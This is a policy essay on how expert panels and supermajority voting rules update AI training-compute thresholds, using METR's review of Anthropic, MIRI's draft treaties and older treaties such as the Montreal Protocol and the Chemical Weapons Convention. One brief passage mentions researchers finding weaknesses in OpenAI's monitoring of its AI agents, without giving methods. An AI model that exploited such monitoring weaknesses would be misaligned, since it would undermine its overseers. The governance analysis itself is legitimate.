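Some of this data is directly relevant to compute thresholds. METR saw Anthropic's historical figures on algorithmic efficiency, which outsiders normally have to estimate from published benchmark scores. METR was also confident that the company's recent acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, so an official who tracked only the size of training runs would have missed the acceleration.

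METR changed its view of what might slow further progress several times as it received more detailed information, and it is still not confident in that part of its assessment. After seeing a private version of the risk report that Anthropic published in August, along with other internal data, it concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. Experts with only the public version would have started from a figure that was too low.

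METR then gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published its main conclusions about risk, with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

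Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that publicly explaining the speed-up would give others a roadmap and so increase the risks METR worries about. This concern is reasonable, but Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and readers can't tell whether a particular redaction protects the public or the company.

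A regulator could avoid much of this problem by requiring two versions of each report, a complete one for the people who set the threshold and a redacted one for everyone else. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see METR's full report, by subpoena if necessary. The EU's rules give the panel a limited legal way to obtain company documents. METR had access because Anthropic agreed to it, and a company that disliked the result could refuse next time.

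Relying on AI companies for access also affects an evaluator's independence. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but KSL reports that AI companies have given it access and tokens, which it uses in its research and engineering. METR still criticized Anthropic in May, concluding that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research (METR, 2026). According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public could not see.

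Holding confidential data also makes reviewers a target. METR reports that in 2026 attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public-facing systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Under the EU's rules, the AI Office can refuse to share documents with the panel if it foresees a security risk, so a panel with weak security may get no data.

METR works faster than a legal review. At sixfold yearly progress, the compute needed for a given capability falls by about a third in 11 weeks and much further over a two-year review cycle. A small team can be even faster. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, took three weeks to find several weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. The EU took almost a year to appoint panel members after its call for experts. A standing panel has to be set up only once,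 and can then send two or three people to examine a new development within days.

### The WHO's advice on cannabis

Even when experts give fast and accurate advice, the political decision can take a long time. The World Health Organization's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence reviews whether drugs are on the right international control lists. Under the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, the WHO then makes a recommendation to the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, which has 53 member governments. The Commission can accept or reject the recommendation but can't replace it with a change of its own.

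In November 2018 the committee completed its first full review of cannabis under the treaty. It advised removing the drug from Schedule IV, a list of substances considered especially harmful and of little medical use, but keeping it in Schedule I, which also carries strict controls. The Commission postponed its vote on this advice in March 2019 and again in March 2020.

The members finally voted on December 2, 2020, with 27 in favor, 25 against and one abstaining. If one supporter had voted against the proposal, it would have failed. It would have failed by a wide margin under a two-thirds rule, since it received 52% of the votes cast for or against.

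The Commission adopted none of the WHO's other cannabis recommendations. One would have set a numerical threshold, exempting preparations made mainly of cannabidiol, which doesn't intoxicate, if they contained no more than 0.2% THC, which does. Most members voted against it.

All the governments had the same scientific review, but they still split almost evenly on the main proposal. The review's findings largely still held when they voted two years later, because cannabis had not changed much. A compute threshold recommended two years before a vote would have been far too high by the time of the vote.

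### Who chooses the acceptable risk

Some people would say that the Commission on Narcotic Drugs was doing its job. Experts can estimate the harm a drug or an AI model might cause, but how much harm to accept in return for its benefits is a political choice. For example, a security researcher who knows how likely a model is to help an attacker has no special authority to decide how many attacks would be acceptable in exchange for a medical advance.

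Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, risk mitigation is acceptable if it is good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Auditors would have to apply this test, and the expert panels would advise on whether particular auditors are fit to do so. A dispute over an auditor's methods could easily become a dispute over how to weigh economic gains against deaths.

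The usual approach is to separate finding facts from choosing limits. In 1983 the US National Research Council recommended that federal agencies clearly distinguish assessing a risk from deciding what to do about it. The 1971 UN Convention on Psychotropic Substances similarly makes the WHO's assessments decisive on medical and scientific matters, but lets governments weigh economic, social and legal factors as well.

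For an AI threshold, a panel could report the probability that various amounts of compute are enough to train a model with a specified dangerous ability. Suppose it estimates 10% for 10^24 FLOP, 50% for 10^25 and 90% for 10^26. Legislators then choose how large a chance of missing a dangerous model they will accept. The threshold is 10^24 FLOP if they accept 10%, or 10^25 if they accept 50% to spare more developers.

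Legislators would not have to repeat this choice at every review. If methods improved sixfold over the next year and nothing else changed, the panel would find a 10% chance at about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, and the threshold would fall to that level. Legislators could still step in if the new threshold covered too many harmless models.

The separation between technical and political judgment is never complete, however. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough to accept a claim, and that this depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. A panel that fears missing a dangerous model will accept weaker evidence than one that fears burdening small developers, and the two could report different probabilities from the same data. A panel that reports only a recommended number therefore makes part of the political choice itself. Members can make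 their judgments easier to challenge by publishing their individual estimates, their reasons and any dissents.

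## What a supermajority requirement does to the chance and direction of change

Experts can estimate the danger at each level of compute, but a legislature or treaty council may still have to vote on the threshold. A supermajority requirement makes any change less likely. It can also loosen the rule in practice, because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling while members disagree and the threshold stays the same.

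### The cost of losing a vote and the cost of reaching one

The economists Buchanan and Tullock, in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), compare two costs that a voting rule imposes on a group's members. One is the cost of being outvoted. If 8 of 15 members can pass a rule, the other 7 may have to pay for something they opposed. This cost shrinks as the required share of votes rises. It reaches zero at unanimity, according to the book's chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* (Econlib), because members will not agree to a proposal that harms them.

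The other is the cost of deciding, meaning the time and bargaining it takes to win enough votes. It rises with the required share, and steeply near unanimity, because each of the last few members can hold out for a concession. If K is the number of votes required, the best K makes this sum as small as possible:

total cost(K) = cost of being outvoted(K) + cost of deciding(K)

If deciding took no time or effort, a rational member would always want unanimity, according to Econlib's *The Rule of Unanimity*. If only the time and effort of deciding mattered, the group should let one person decide, according to Econlib's *The Costs of Decision-Making*. The theory gives no reason to treat one half as the natural compromise between these two rules. Buchanan regarded simple majority as one of many justifiable rules, as the Fraser Institute's *The Essential James Buchanan* (2023) explains.

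The sum leaves out the harm from doing nothing. A member who can veto every proposal can block bad changes but can still be harmed by an old rule that no longer works. The political scientist Douglas Rae made this objection to unanimity in 1975, and it applies strongly to a compute threshold, which becomes more outdated every month.

Supermajority requirements have advantages. They give stability to developers, who may plan a large training run a year ahead and would not want a few changed votes to reverse the rules in the meantime. Broad support also makes compliance more likely, which is important in a treaty that members have to enforce on their own companies. And majority votes can produce cycles when members decide several numbers together, such as a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. One majority may prefer package B to A, another C to B, and another A to C. The economists Andrew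 Caplin and Barry Nalebuff proved in 1988 that requiring about 64% of the votes prevents such cycles in a large group whose preferences are not too polarized.

A supermajority requirement makes it harder to lobby for a new threshold but easier to lobby against one, so supporters are only half right when they also argue that it resists lobbying. On a 15-member council, a company that wants a new threshold has to win over 8 members under a simple majority, 10 under two thirds and 12 under three quarters. A company that wants to keep the old one needs only 8, 6 or 4. A developer whose best models have slipped below an outdated threshold wants to keep it, so a stricter voting rule makes its lobbying easier.

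### How often a change passes

Take a council of 15 members, all voting, and suppose that each independently backs a change with probability 0.6. If the change needs K votes, its chance of passing is

P = Σ C(15, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(15−k), for k from K to 15

That comes to about 79% under a simple majority, 40% under two thirds and 9% under three quarters. The table gives the results for other levels of support.

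| Each member's chance of backing the change | Majority (8 votes) | Two thirds (10) | Three quarters (12) | Unanimity (15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 15% | 2% | below 0.01% |
| 0.6 | 79% | 40% | 9% | 0.05% |
| 0.7 | 95% | 72% | 30% | 0.5% |
| 0.8 | 99.6% | 94% | 65% | 4% |
| 0.9 | above 99.9% | 99.8% | 94% | 21% |

A proposal that fails also has to wait for the next review. If members formed their views afresh at every review, a proposal with support of 0.6 would need an average of 2.5 attempts under a two-thirds requirement and 11 under a three-quarters requirement. With reviews every two years, that means 5 years and 22 years. But most members would keep their views from one review to the next, so a proposal that failed once would probably fail again unless something happened in between.

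The assumption that members decide independently matters even more. Suppose the evidence is striking half the time, and each member then backs the change with probability 0.9. The other half of the time it is ambiguous, and the probability is 0.3. Average support is still 0.6, but the change now passes 52% of the time under a majority rule, 50% under two thirds and 47% under three quarters. The voting rule makes little difference because the share of members in favor is usually either above all three thresholds or below all three.

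A supermajority rule mostly blocks changes with mild, scattered support, which probably include routine updates to a threshold. Training methods improve a little every month, usually without any event that would persuade the whole council to act. The rule does little to stop a response to a disaster that alarms every government.

### Which numbers a council cannot move

We can number the 15 members from the lowest preferred threshold to the highest and assume that each favors whichever option is closer to their own preference. Under a two-thirds rule, the council can raise the threshold only if members 6 to 15 all want it higher, so the current threshold must be below member 6's preference. The council can lower it only if members 1 to 10 all want it lower, so the current threshold must be above member 10's preference. If the threshold is between those two preferences, the council cannot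 change it. In general, a council of n members that needs K votes cannot change a threshold between the preferences of members n − K + 1 and K.

To put this in FLOP, suppose the 8th member would choose 10^25 and each member's choice is about 1.8 times the one before. The lowest choice is then 1.8 × 10^23 and the highest 5.6 × 10^26. This spread is plausible, since Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed treaty proposals whose thresholds for regulation ran from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a 10,000-fold range.

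Suppose also that the threshold starts at 10^25 and that every member wants to keep covering the same capabilities. As training methods improve, all 15 members' preferred thresholds fall by a factor of g each year. The last two columns show how long it takes before enough members want a cut.

| Votes needed | Numbers the council cannot move at the start (FLOP) | Delay at g = 6 | Delay at g = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
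| 8 | only 10^25 | none | none |
| 10 | 3.2 × 10^24 to 3.2 × 10^25 | 8 months | 13 months |
| 12 | 10^24 to 10^26 | 15 months | 25 months |
| 15 | 1.8 × 10^23 to 5.6 × 10^26 | 27 months | 44 months |

The council doesn't catch up after this delay. If it then makes small cuts whenever it has the votes, the threshold follows the preference of the last member needed to pass a cut. Under a two-thirds rule that is the 10th member, who wants a threshold about 3 times as high as the 8th member does. Under a three-quarters rule the threshold stays 10 times as high as the 8th member wants, and under unanimity it stays 56 times as high.

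In *Part III* of a series on AI chips that could enforce international agreements, Aarne and Petrie (2025) similarly conclude that in any system where several governments must all approve a rule, the most risk-tolerant government largely determines how much risk the system accepts. Adding governments makes this worse, because a new one may be even more risk-tolerant.

The council may make a larger cut when it catches up if someone else writes the proposals. Suppose the threshold has risen to three times what the 10th member wants, and this member considers a number three times too low equally bad. They will then accept any cut of up to ninefold, because a ninefold cut would leave the threshold three times too low, which is no worse for them than the existing number. An official with the sole right to make proposals could wait until the threshold was badly out of date and then propose a larger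 cut than most members would have chosen.

### When doing nothing loosens the rule

A supermajority requirement normally protects an agreement from hasty changes. When the agreement sets a fixed compute limit, the requirement makes that number hard to change even as the limit on capability weakens. A minority of council members who want looser rules can get them over time without proposing anything, as long as they have enough votes to block cuts to the limit.

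If the threshold triggers duties rather than a ban, inaction also burdens developers as more ordinary models cross the threshold. A stalled council can therefore leave both sides worse off. This gives them a reason to compromise, for example by combining a lower compute threshold with an exemption for small companies.

In the system Aarne and Petrie describe, doing nothing would instead make the rules stricter. Each AI chip would contain a processor that enforces the agreed rules, which would arrive as software updates. A group of major governments would all have to sign each update, which would expire after, for example, three months. If they did not sign a new one by then, the chips would lock down.

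Bargaining power then shifts to any government that would mind a shutdown less than the others. It could refuse to sign until it got concessions on something else. Aarne and Petrie would reduce this danger by letting a majority of the signing governments extend the existing rules. They point out that a majority could abuse this too, since in a system with three governments, two could threaten to shut down the third. Another option is for the chips to fall back to a basic set of rules that still allows small computations, but this would be hard to build at first.

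A less drastic way to change the default is to lower the limit on a fixed schedule and have the council vote only on departures from it. If the schedule matched actual progress, a two-thirds rule for departures would make it hard to change the permitted level of capability, rather than the numerical limit, which is closer to what people usually want from a supermajority.

### MIRI's easy rule for numbers

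The most detailed AI example comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop anyone from creating artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. MIRI has published two versions of a proposed treaty, with different voting rules. No government has adopted either version, and MIRI describes its numbers as guesses that need more study.

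One version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its *Article IV* would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. Governments would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to a new international agency before the runs began.

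The agency would have a 15-member Executive Council, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. Under *Article III* of If Anyone Builds It, the Director-General, who heads the agency's technical staff, proposes changes to the limits. The council tries to reach consensus for 24 hours, then decides by a majority of the members present and voting. Exemptions are harder to get. For example, the council can let a medical project exceed the limit only by a two-thirds vote, and only if the Director-General considers the activity safe.

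The main text is much harder to change. Under Article XIV of *If Anyone Builds It*, a third of the parties must support considering an amendment, and a single negative vote defeats it. If the council recommends the amendment, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days. In a large treaty, near-universal support may not be enough. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, has 193 parties. If each had an independent 1% chance of objecting to an amendment, it would have about a 14% chance of passing (0.99^193).

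Because AI changes quickly and the questions are technical, MIRI chose a rule that makes numbers easy to update. It acknowledges that world leaders may hesitate to give technical staff so much power, but it expects those staff to doubt that diplomats can settle difficult technical questions and adapt fast enough. MIRI suggests that negotiators could also set a separate procedure for each definition, depending on how much it matters and how quickly technology might make it outdated.

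The whole treaty would be reviewed every three years, though MIRI says this interval may have to be shorter. The FLOP limits could be changed between reviews. The agency could test models trained within the limits to learn how much capability a given amount of compute now produces.

The Director-General could change the limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This power is of little use against gradual progress, since even if efficiency tripled every year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by only about 9% in a month. It would matter after a sudden breakthrough. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language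 models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2.

After another breakthrough of that size, a run of 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP could do what 10^24 did before, and the Director-General could lower the limit to match. Other limits would also have to change. MIRI would allow groups of up to 16 H100s (a standard Nvidia AI chip) outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. They would reach 1.4 × 10^23 in just over three months, so the old cluster limit would no longer prevent secret training above the new FLOP limit. The emergency power also covers cluster size.

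MIRI intends the draft treaty's strict amendment rule to protect it against short-term pressure to relax thresholds, but the council can change the FLOP limits without an amendment. Raising the limit for every developer takes at most 8 votes, fewer than the 10 needed to exempt one medical project. If only the minimum of 10 members attend, 6 votes could be enough to raise the limit.

Opponents could argue that a very large increase changes the treaty's purpose and so needs an amendment. Apart from that, the main safeguard is that the Director-General would have to propose the increase, and the council can replace the Director-General only by a two-thirds vote. This safeguard would fail if the Director-General favored looser limits.

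### A council of two

The 15-member council would also give the United States and China, which lead the world in AI, only two votes between them. Eight of the ten elected members could lower the limit even if all five permanent members objected. A government with so much at stake in AI would probably refuse to join or would leave after losing an important vote.

Scher and colleagues (November 2025) replace this body with a council that initially has only two members, the United States and China. A Coalition Technical Body could change the FLOP limits, but either country could veto its decisions. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) keeps this arrangement.

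| Decision | 15-member version | US–China version |
|---|---|---|
| Change a FLOP limit | majority of those voting | technical body decides; either member can veto |
| Exempt an activity | two thirds, and the Director-General considers it safe | technical body decides; either member can veto |
| Keep an emergency change after 30 days | majority of those voting | both members approve |
| Amend the main text | no party votes against | both members approve |
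| Review the treaty | every three years | every three years |

Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer parties have to approve a change. That is true of the main text, where two governments would have to approve a change instead of a hundred or more. It is less clear for the FLOP limits, because two governments can negotiate faster but either one can block a change. If each independently supports a cut with probability 0.6, both support it only 36% of the time, while a majority of 15 voters with the same probability would support it 79% of the time.

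Much then depends on what happens if a government stays silent. An ordinary change by the technical body stands unless somebody vetoes it, so a government with mild doubts can let it pass. An emergency change lapses after 30 days unless both governments approve it. This is strange, because a cut urgent enough to make overnight would be harder to keep than a routine one. In the same example, if the emergency cut stayed in force unless both governments rejected it, it would survive 84% of the time instead of 36%.

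The US–China version is stricter about individual training runs. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any run above 10^22 FLOP, and such runs could use only training methods on an approved list. If the two governments stopped cooperating, new runs and new methods would have to wait, while the old FLOP limit stayed in force. In the 15-member version, by contrast, a reported run may go ahead if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend that period.

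Besides using votes to keep the limits current, both versions of MIRI's proposal restrict research into better training methods. If governments could enforce this restriction, the limits would become outdated more slowly. Scher and colleagues consider it necessary because limits can only be lowered so far in practice. If training efficiency tripled every year, the largest safe unmonitored cluster would shrink from 16 H100s to fewer than 2 after two years. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor consumer computers, which may be impossible and which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable.

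Even with the research ban, the starting limit has only a small margin. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If progress reduces the compute needed threefold each year, a developer could match it within the limit of 10^24 FLOP after one year. At sixfold yearly progress, this would take about seven months.

### Proposals that leave the vote open

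An earlier treaty draft, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), has a stricter timetable but gives less detail on how the parties would decide. It would ban models above 10^24 FLOP (the Moratorium Threshold) and regulate those above 10^21. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the Moratorium Threshold. The draft states that dangerous AI will take less compute over time, and according to its summary, both thresholds are expected to fall.

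A yearly meeting limits the error between reviews to a factor of three or six if every meeting ends in a correction. But the articles on reviewing the thresholds do not say how many votes a correction needs. Miotti proposes that the parties negotiate to create an agency that would later adjust both thresholds. Until it exists, the parties would have to agree on a voting rule themselves. When they did so, each government would already know roughly which way it wanted the threshold to move, and would favor a rule that helped it.

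Other proposals also emphasize timing. Scholefield and colleagues find that treaty proposals recognize the need for periodic revision, and they cite Heim and Koessler's suggestion that revisions might come as often as every couple of months. At that pace, the threshold would be only 20% too high before each correction if progress were threefold a year, and 35% too high if it were sixfold. A large conference could hardly negotiate a new number six times a year, so this schedule would work only if the members delegated the decision.

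Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would set a compute threshold for oversight and let a network of national AI safety institutes pause development of any model whose risks were unacceptable. The exact threshold therefore matters less for models above it, but models below it would still be exempt from the mandatory audits.

### Making it easier to tighten than to loosen

If inaction favors looser rules, a council could compensate by requiring fewer votes to lower the limit than to raise it. Suppose 8 of 15 members can lower it and 10 must agree to raise it. In the earlier example, the limit would no longer get stuck above 10^25, the 8th member's choice. As training methods improved, the same 8 members could cut the limit as often as necessary.

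Raising the limit would be slower, which is a drawback if the council has wrongly lowered it. Suppose a false alarm leads the council to cut the limit from 10^25 to 10^24. Once the alarm has passed, 11 members want a higher limit. A two-thirds rule would let them reverse at least part of the cut, but if raising the limit required three-quarters, they would be one vote short.

A member who would accept a temporary cut might vote against it if undoing it took 10 or 12 votes, so a strict rule for loosening thresholds can also discourage tightening them. One remedy is to let cuts expire after a year unless a majority renews them. MIRI's emergency changes work this way with a 30-day limit, but a year would give the council more time to collect evidence.

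*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) gives a good argument for a strict rule for loosening limits. Raising a compute limit far enough is equivalent to ending the agreement. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, parties to a treaty with no termination clause can generally end it only if they all consent. If a simple majority can raise the limit without restriction, it can achieve almost the same result with far fewer votes.

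Finke also shows why some governments would object to a strict rule. They expect large economic gains from AI and would want a realistic way to resume development once it was safe. Experts could decide when that was, but a government might weigh unemployment against the risk of losing control of AI differently, or be willing to take more risk. Finke recommends starting with a fixed period of restrictions, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for relaxing them.

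Aarne and Petrie describe how a coalition might use an easy rule for tightening to restrict a type of chip or model that mainly one country uses, either for political reasons or to force that country to share its technology. A leading AI power would therefore demand enough votes to block new rules by itself. If it got them, tightening would again depend on the most reluctant major government. Aarne and Petrie think governments might accept a supermajority without individual vetoes if they were unsure enough about who would be outvoted. The United States and China could hardly be that unsure today.

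A government can also resist by withdrawing. Both MIRI versions require 12 months' notice and would have a departing country give up or disable its large AI clusters. Finke recommends only four months, because the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about that long, and members would need time to respond if an outsider started to catch up. A shorter notice period makes joining less risky, but it also lets an outvoted government escape a cut sooner. Other members would have to consider this before every vote, even if none had a formal veto.

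An asymmetric rule can also favor loosening. The FRONTIER Act's increase-only rule is an extreme case. Aarne and Petrie discuss a similar one-way rule for their chips, under which restrictions could only be loosened. They think it might make sense if governments set very strict limits after a major incident and then relaxed them as they learned what was safe. But they warn that even then, better algorithms could eventually make computations below the first limit dangerous.

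Part of the disagreement about asymmetric rules comes from measuring strictness in FLOP. If training becomes three times as efficient and the council cuts the limit to a third, developers can still build models as capable as before. A treaty could let a simple majority make cuts that only offset measured efficiency gains, and require two thirds for any larger cut or any increase. A government outvoted on an offsetting cut would then keep all the capability the treaty had allowed it. Governments would instead argue about the size of the efficiency gain. Estimates of threefold and sixfold progress a year differ by a factor of two after one year and four after two.

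## How existing treaties have changed technical limits

No AI treaty is in force yet, so evidence on how these voting rules work in practice must come from older agreements. Treaties on ozone-depleting chemicals, chemical weapons, trade in hazardous chemicals and pollution from ships all let their members change a technical list or limit without ratifying a new text. The results vary widely. A tighter limit on an ozone-depleting chemical has bound nearly every country within eight months of its adoption, while governments have been arguing since 2006 about whether to add one kind of asbestos to a list.

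### Ozone: quick to tighten, slow to add

The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* limits how much of certain ozone-depleting chemicals each country may produce and consume. Article 2 lets the parties (the governments that have ratified the treaty) change those limits by an "adjustment" at one of their meetings. The secretariat must circulate the proposal at least six months before the meeting. The parties then try to reach consensus. If they can't, the proposal needs two thirds of the votes cast, including majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting.

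An adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it. It takes effect six months after the UN Secretary-General formally circulates it, unless the parties choose another date. A government that won't accept the new limit has to leave the treaty. The parties have so far adopted adjustments by consensus, so the voting rule has mattered mainly because parties know they can be outvoted.

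The double majority makes a proposal easier to block than an ordinary two-thirds rule would. Suppose 150 developing and 45 developed countries vote. Under a two-thirds rule, a proposal would need 130 of the 195 votes, so it would take 66 opponents to defeat it. With the double majority, 23 of the 45 developed countries are enough.

The original rule favored the largest users of the chemicals even more. It required the two-thirds majority to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances. The London Amendment of 1990 replaced that condition with the double majority, according to its text from the UNEP Ozone Secretariat. A similar formula for AI, with votes weighted by computing power, would give the United States and China a joint veto, and perhaps one each.

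At least every four years, the parties must assess whether the controls are adequate. They must convene expert panels at least a year before each assessment, and the panels then have a year to report.

The parties made the 2007 adjustment despite concerns about technology and funding. It covered HCFCs, refrigerants that industry had adopted as a less harmful replacement for CFCs, which did most of the damage to the ozone layer. Developing countries were producing more HCFCs, partly because a carbon-credit scheme under the Kyoto Protocol had unintentionally rewarded it, according to IISD (2008). When the parties met that September, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel recommended a faster phase-out. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–21 September 2007* (2007) records that China named a lack of alternative technologies as one obstacle, and that Colombia and Brazil tied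 their support to funding. The treaty already had a fund that pays developing countries' extra costs, and donors had pledged over $2 billion to it by then.

The parties agreed by the end of the week. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIX/6*, developing countries, which previously had until 2040 to stop using HCFCs, would freeze their consumption in 2013 at its average level for 2009 and 2010. They would cut it by 10% in 2015, 35% in 2020 and 67.5% in 2025, and end it in 2030 apart from a small allowance, mostly for servicing old equipment.

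The meeting closed on September 21, 2007, and the new limits became binding about eight months later, on May 14, 2008. Earlier adjustments took about as long. The first, adopted on June 29, 1990, took effect on March 7, 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). Most of those adopted on December 7, 1995, took effect on August 5, 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments*. With the six months' notice, the shortest realistic time from proposal to legal effect is about 14 months.

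An adjustment can only change the controls on chemicals that the treaty already covers. To add a new chemical, the parties have to amend the treaty, and an amendment binds only the governments that ratify it. The Beijing Amendment, which added bromochloromethane, was adopted in 1999 and came into force in 2002. By September 2007, only 132 of the 191 parties had ratified it, so the other 59 had no duty to follow it. The HCFC adjustment, by contrast, bound all 191 within eight months.

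Amendments take longer almost entirely because governments have to ratify them. The size of the majority has little effect, since an amendment also passes with two thirds if consensus fails. An AI treaty could therefore require a large majority and still act fairly quickly, as long as governments didn't have to ratify each new limit.

The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added HFCs, a later generation of refrigerants that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. Adding them required ratification, as the text in the FCDO's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024) confirms. The amendment included a schedule of falling limits, under which most developing countries start at 100% of their baseline in 2024 and must get down to 20% by 2045. The parties can revise this schedule by adjustment, which is faster because it doesn't require another ratification.

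### Chemical weapons: 600 days to list Novichok

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans all chemical weapons, whether or not the chemicals are listed in its schedules. The schedules determine which chemicals countries have to declare and open to inspection, and Schedule 1 has the strictest rules. Since the ban doesn't depend on the schedules, an outdated schedule is less serious than an outdated compute threshold in a law like California's.

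Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention provides a simplified procedure for changing the schedules. Any member can propose a change. The Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has 60 days to evaluate it, and the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council then has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the Council recommends the change, it passes unless a member objects within another 90 days. If a member does object, the decision goes to the yearly Conference of all members, which tries for consensus and can otherwise decide by a two-thirds vote. An approved change takes effect for every member 180 days after the formal notice, and no member can opt out.

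If no one objects, the process takes about 360 days (90 + 90 + 180). Members have added chemicals only once, and that took much longer.

In March 2018, attackers used a Novichok nerve agent to try to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, in Salisbury, England. On October 16 that year, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands jointly proposed a change to Schedule 1 (OPCW, *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals*, 2019).

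| Date | Event | Days since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| October 16, 2018 | three governments submit their proposal | 0 |
| January 14, 2019 | Executive Council recommends it | 90 |
| November 27, 2019 | Conference adopts it, together with a Russian proposal | 407 |
| December 10, 2019 | Director-General sends the formal notice | 420 |
| June 7, 2020 | changes take effect for all members | 600 |

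Most of the delay came between January and November. Russia objected at first but changed its position after the other states accepted its proposal to list further types of chemicals, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. The Conference then adopted both proposals together. No delegation asked to speak, according to CBW Events.

Russia got something in return for agreeing, but it was also in a weak position. In June 2018 the same body had voted 82 to 24, over Russia's opposition, to let the OPCW name those responsible for chemical attacks. If Russia had held out in 2019, the other states could probably have won a two-thirds vote again. The option of a vote seems to have made consensus easier to reach, since Russia stood to gain more from a bargain than from a defeat.

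Novichok agents were among the first chemicals that members added to the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules after it came into force in 1997, according to Chemistry World. The Soviet Union had developed them during the Cold War, so Schedule 1 was incomplete from the start. The procedure for adding them took 20 months, but nobody started it for over 20 years, until 2018. The Convention has a Scientific Advisory Board, but no rule requires it to review the schedules at fixed intervals and propose additions. Governments also had a reason to avoid the subject, because a public list shows would-be attackers which compounds work.

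### Asbestos: what one objection can do

Under the Rotterdam Convention, importing countries receive information about the hazards of chemicals listed in Annex III and decide whether to accept shipments. Exporting countries have to respect those decisions, but the convention itself doesn't ban any chemical. The listing process starts when countries in at least two regions report that they have banned or severely restricted a chemical. A Chemical Review Committee of experts examines the reports and may recommend listing the chemical. The conference of all parties then has to agree by consensus.

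The parties to the Rotterdam Convention can list a chemical quickly when none of them objects. They listed the pesticide carbosulfan in May 2025, and the listing took effect for all parties on October 22, according to the decision text. That took about five and a half months, less time than an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol takes.

The Rotterdam Convention's conference has been considering chrysotile, or white asbestos, since 2006. The committee had recommended listing it on health grounds. In 2011, Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam opposed the listing, according to Insurance Journal (2011). Canada dropped its opposition the following year, but the listing still failed because other exporters objected. Russia and Kazakhstan account for as much as 70% of world production, according to Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention’s list of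 hazardous substances*. The industry's association argues that the body clears chrysotile more easily than other types of asbestos, but most health experts still consider it dangerous.

Supporters of a listing have tried to change the rule instead. In 2017, twelve African countries proposed letting a three-quarters majority list a chemical. Australia and Switzerland later led a milder proposal, which would have left Annex III unchanged and created a new annex for chemicals on which the parties could not reach consensus. Only countries that joined the new annex would have voted on its contents. During the debate, Russia twice appealed against holding a vote, and the parties had to settle each appeal by secret ballot, according to the International Ban Asbestos Secretariat's *UN Convention Defiled*.

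The amendment needed a three-quarters majority and received 92 votes to 32, or 74.2%. OHS Reps' *Narrow defeat in bid for global right to know* gives the shortfall as seven votes, but these totals imply a shortfall of one, since 93 of 124 would have been enough. The margin was small either way. Even if the amendment had passed, it would still have had to wait for governments to ratify it.

The parties can amend the Convention's main text over the objections of a quarter of those voting, but a single government can keep a chemical off the list. Negotiators presumably required consensus because a listing affects trade. A government whose country exports a chemical has a strong reason to veto its listing, and the treaty needs exporters' cooperation.

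The latest conference met in Geneva from April 28 to May 9, 2025. Besides carbosulfan, the parties listed certain formulations of another pesticide, fenthion, which had been on their agenda since at least 2017. They could not agree on eight other recommended listings, including chrysotile, mercury, the weedkiller paraquat and methyl bromide. They can next consider these at the conference in Panama City, tentatively scheduled for April 19 to 30, 2027, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025).

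Methyl bromide allows an unusually direct comparison between the Montreal Protocol and the Rotterdam Convention because it has come up under both. It damages the ozone layer, so the Montreal Protocol required developed countries to phase it out by 2005 and developing countries by 2015, with exceptions such as treating cargo for pests. Under the Rotterdam Convention, largely the same governments can't agree to tell importers about its hazards. That decision requires consensus, so the small group of remaining users and sellers can block it.

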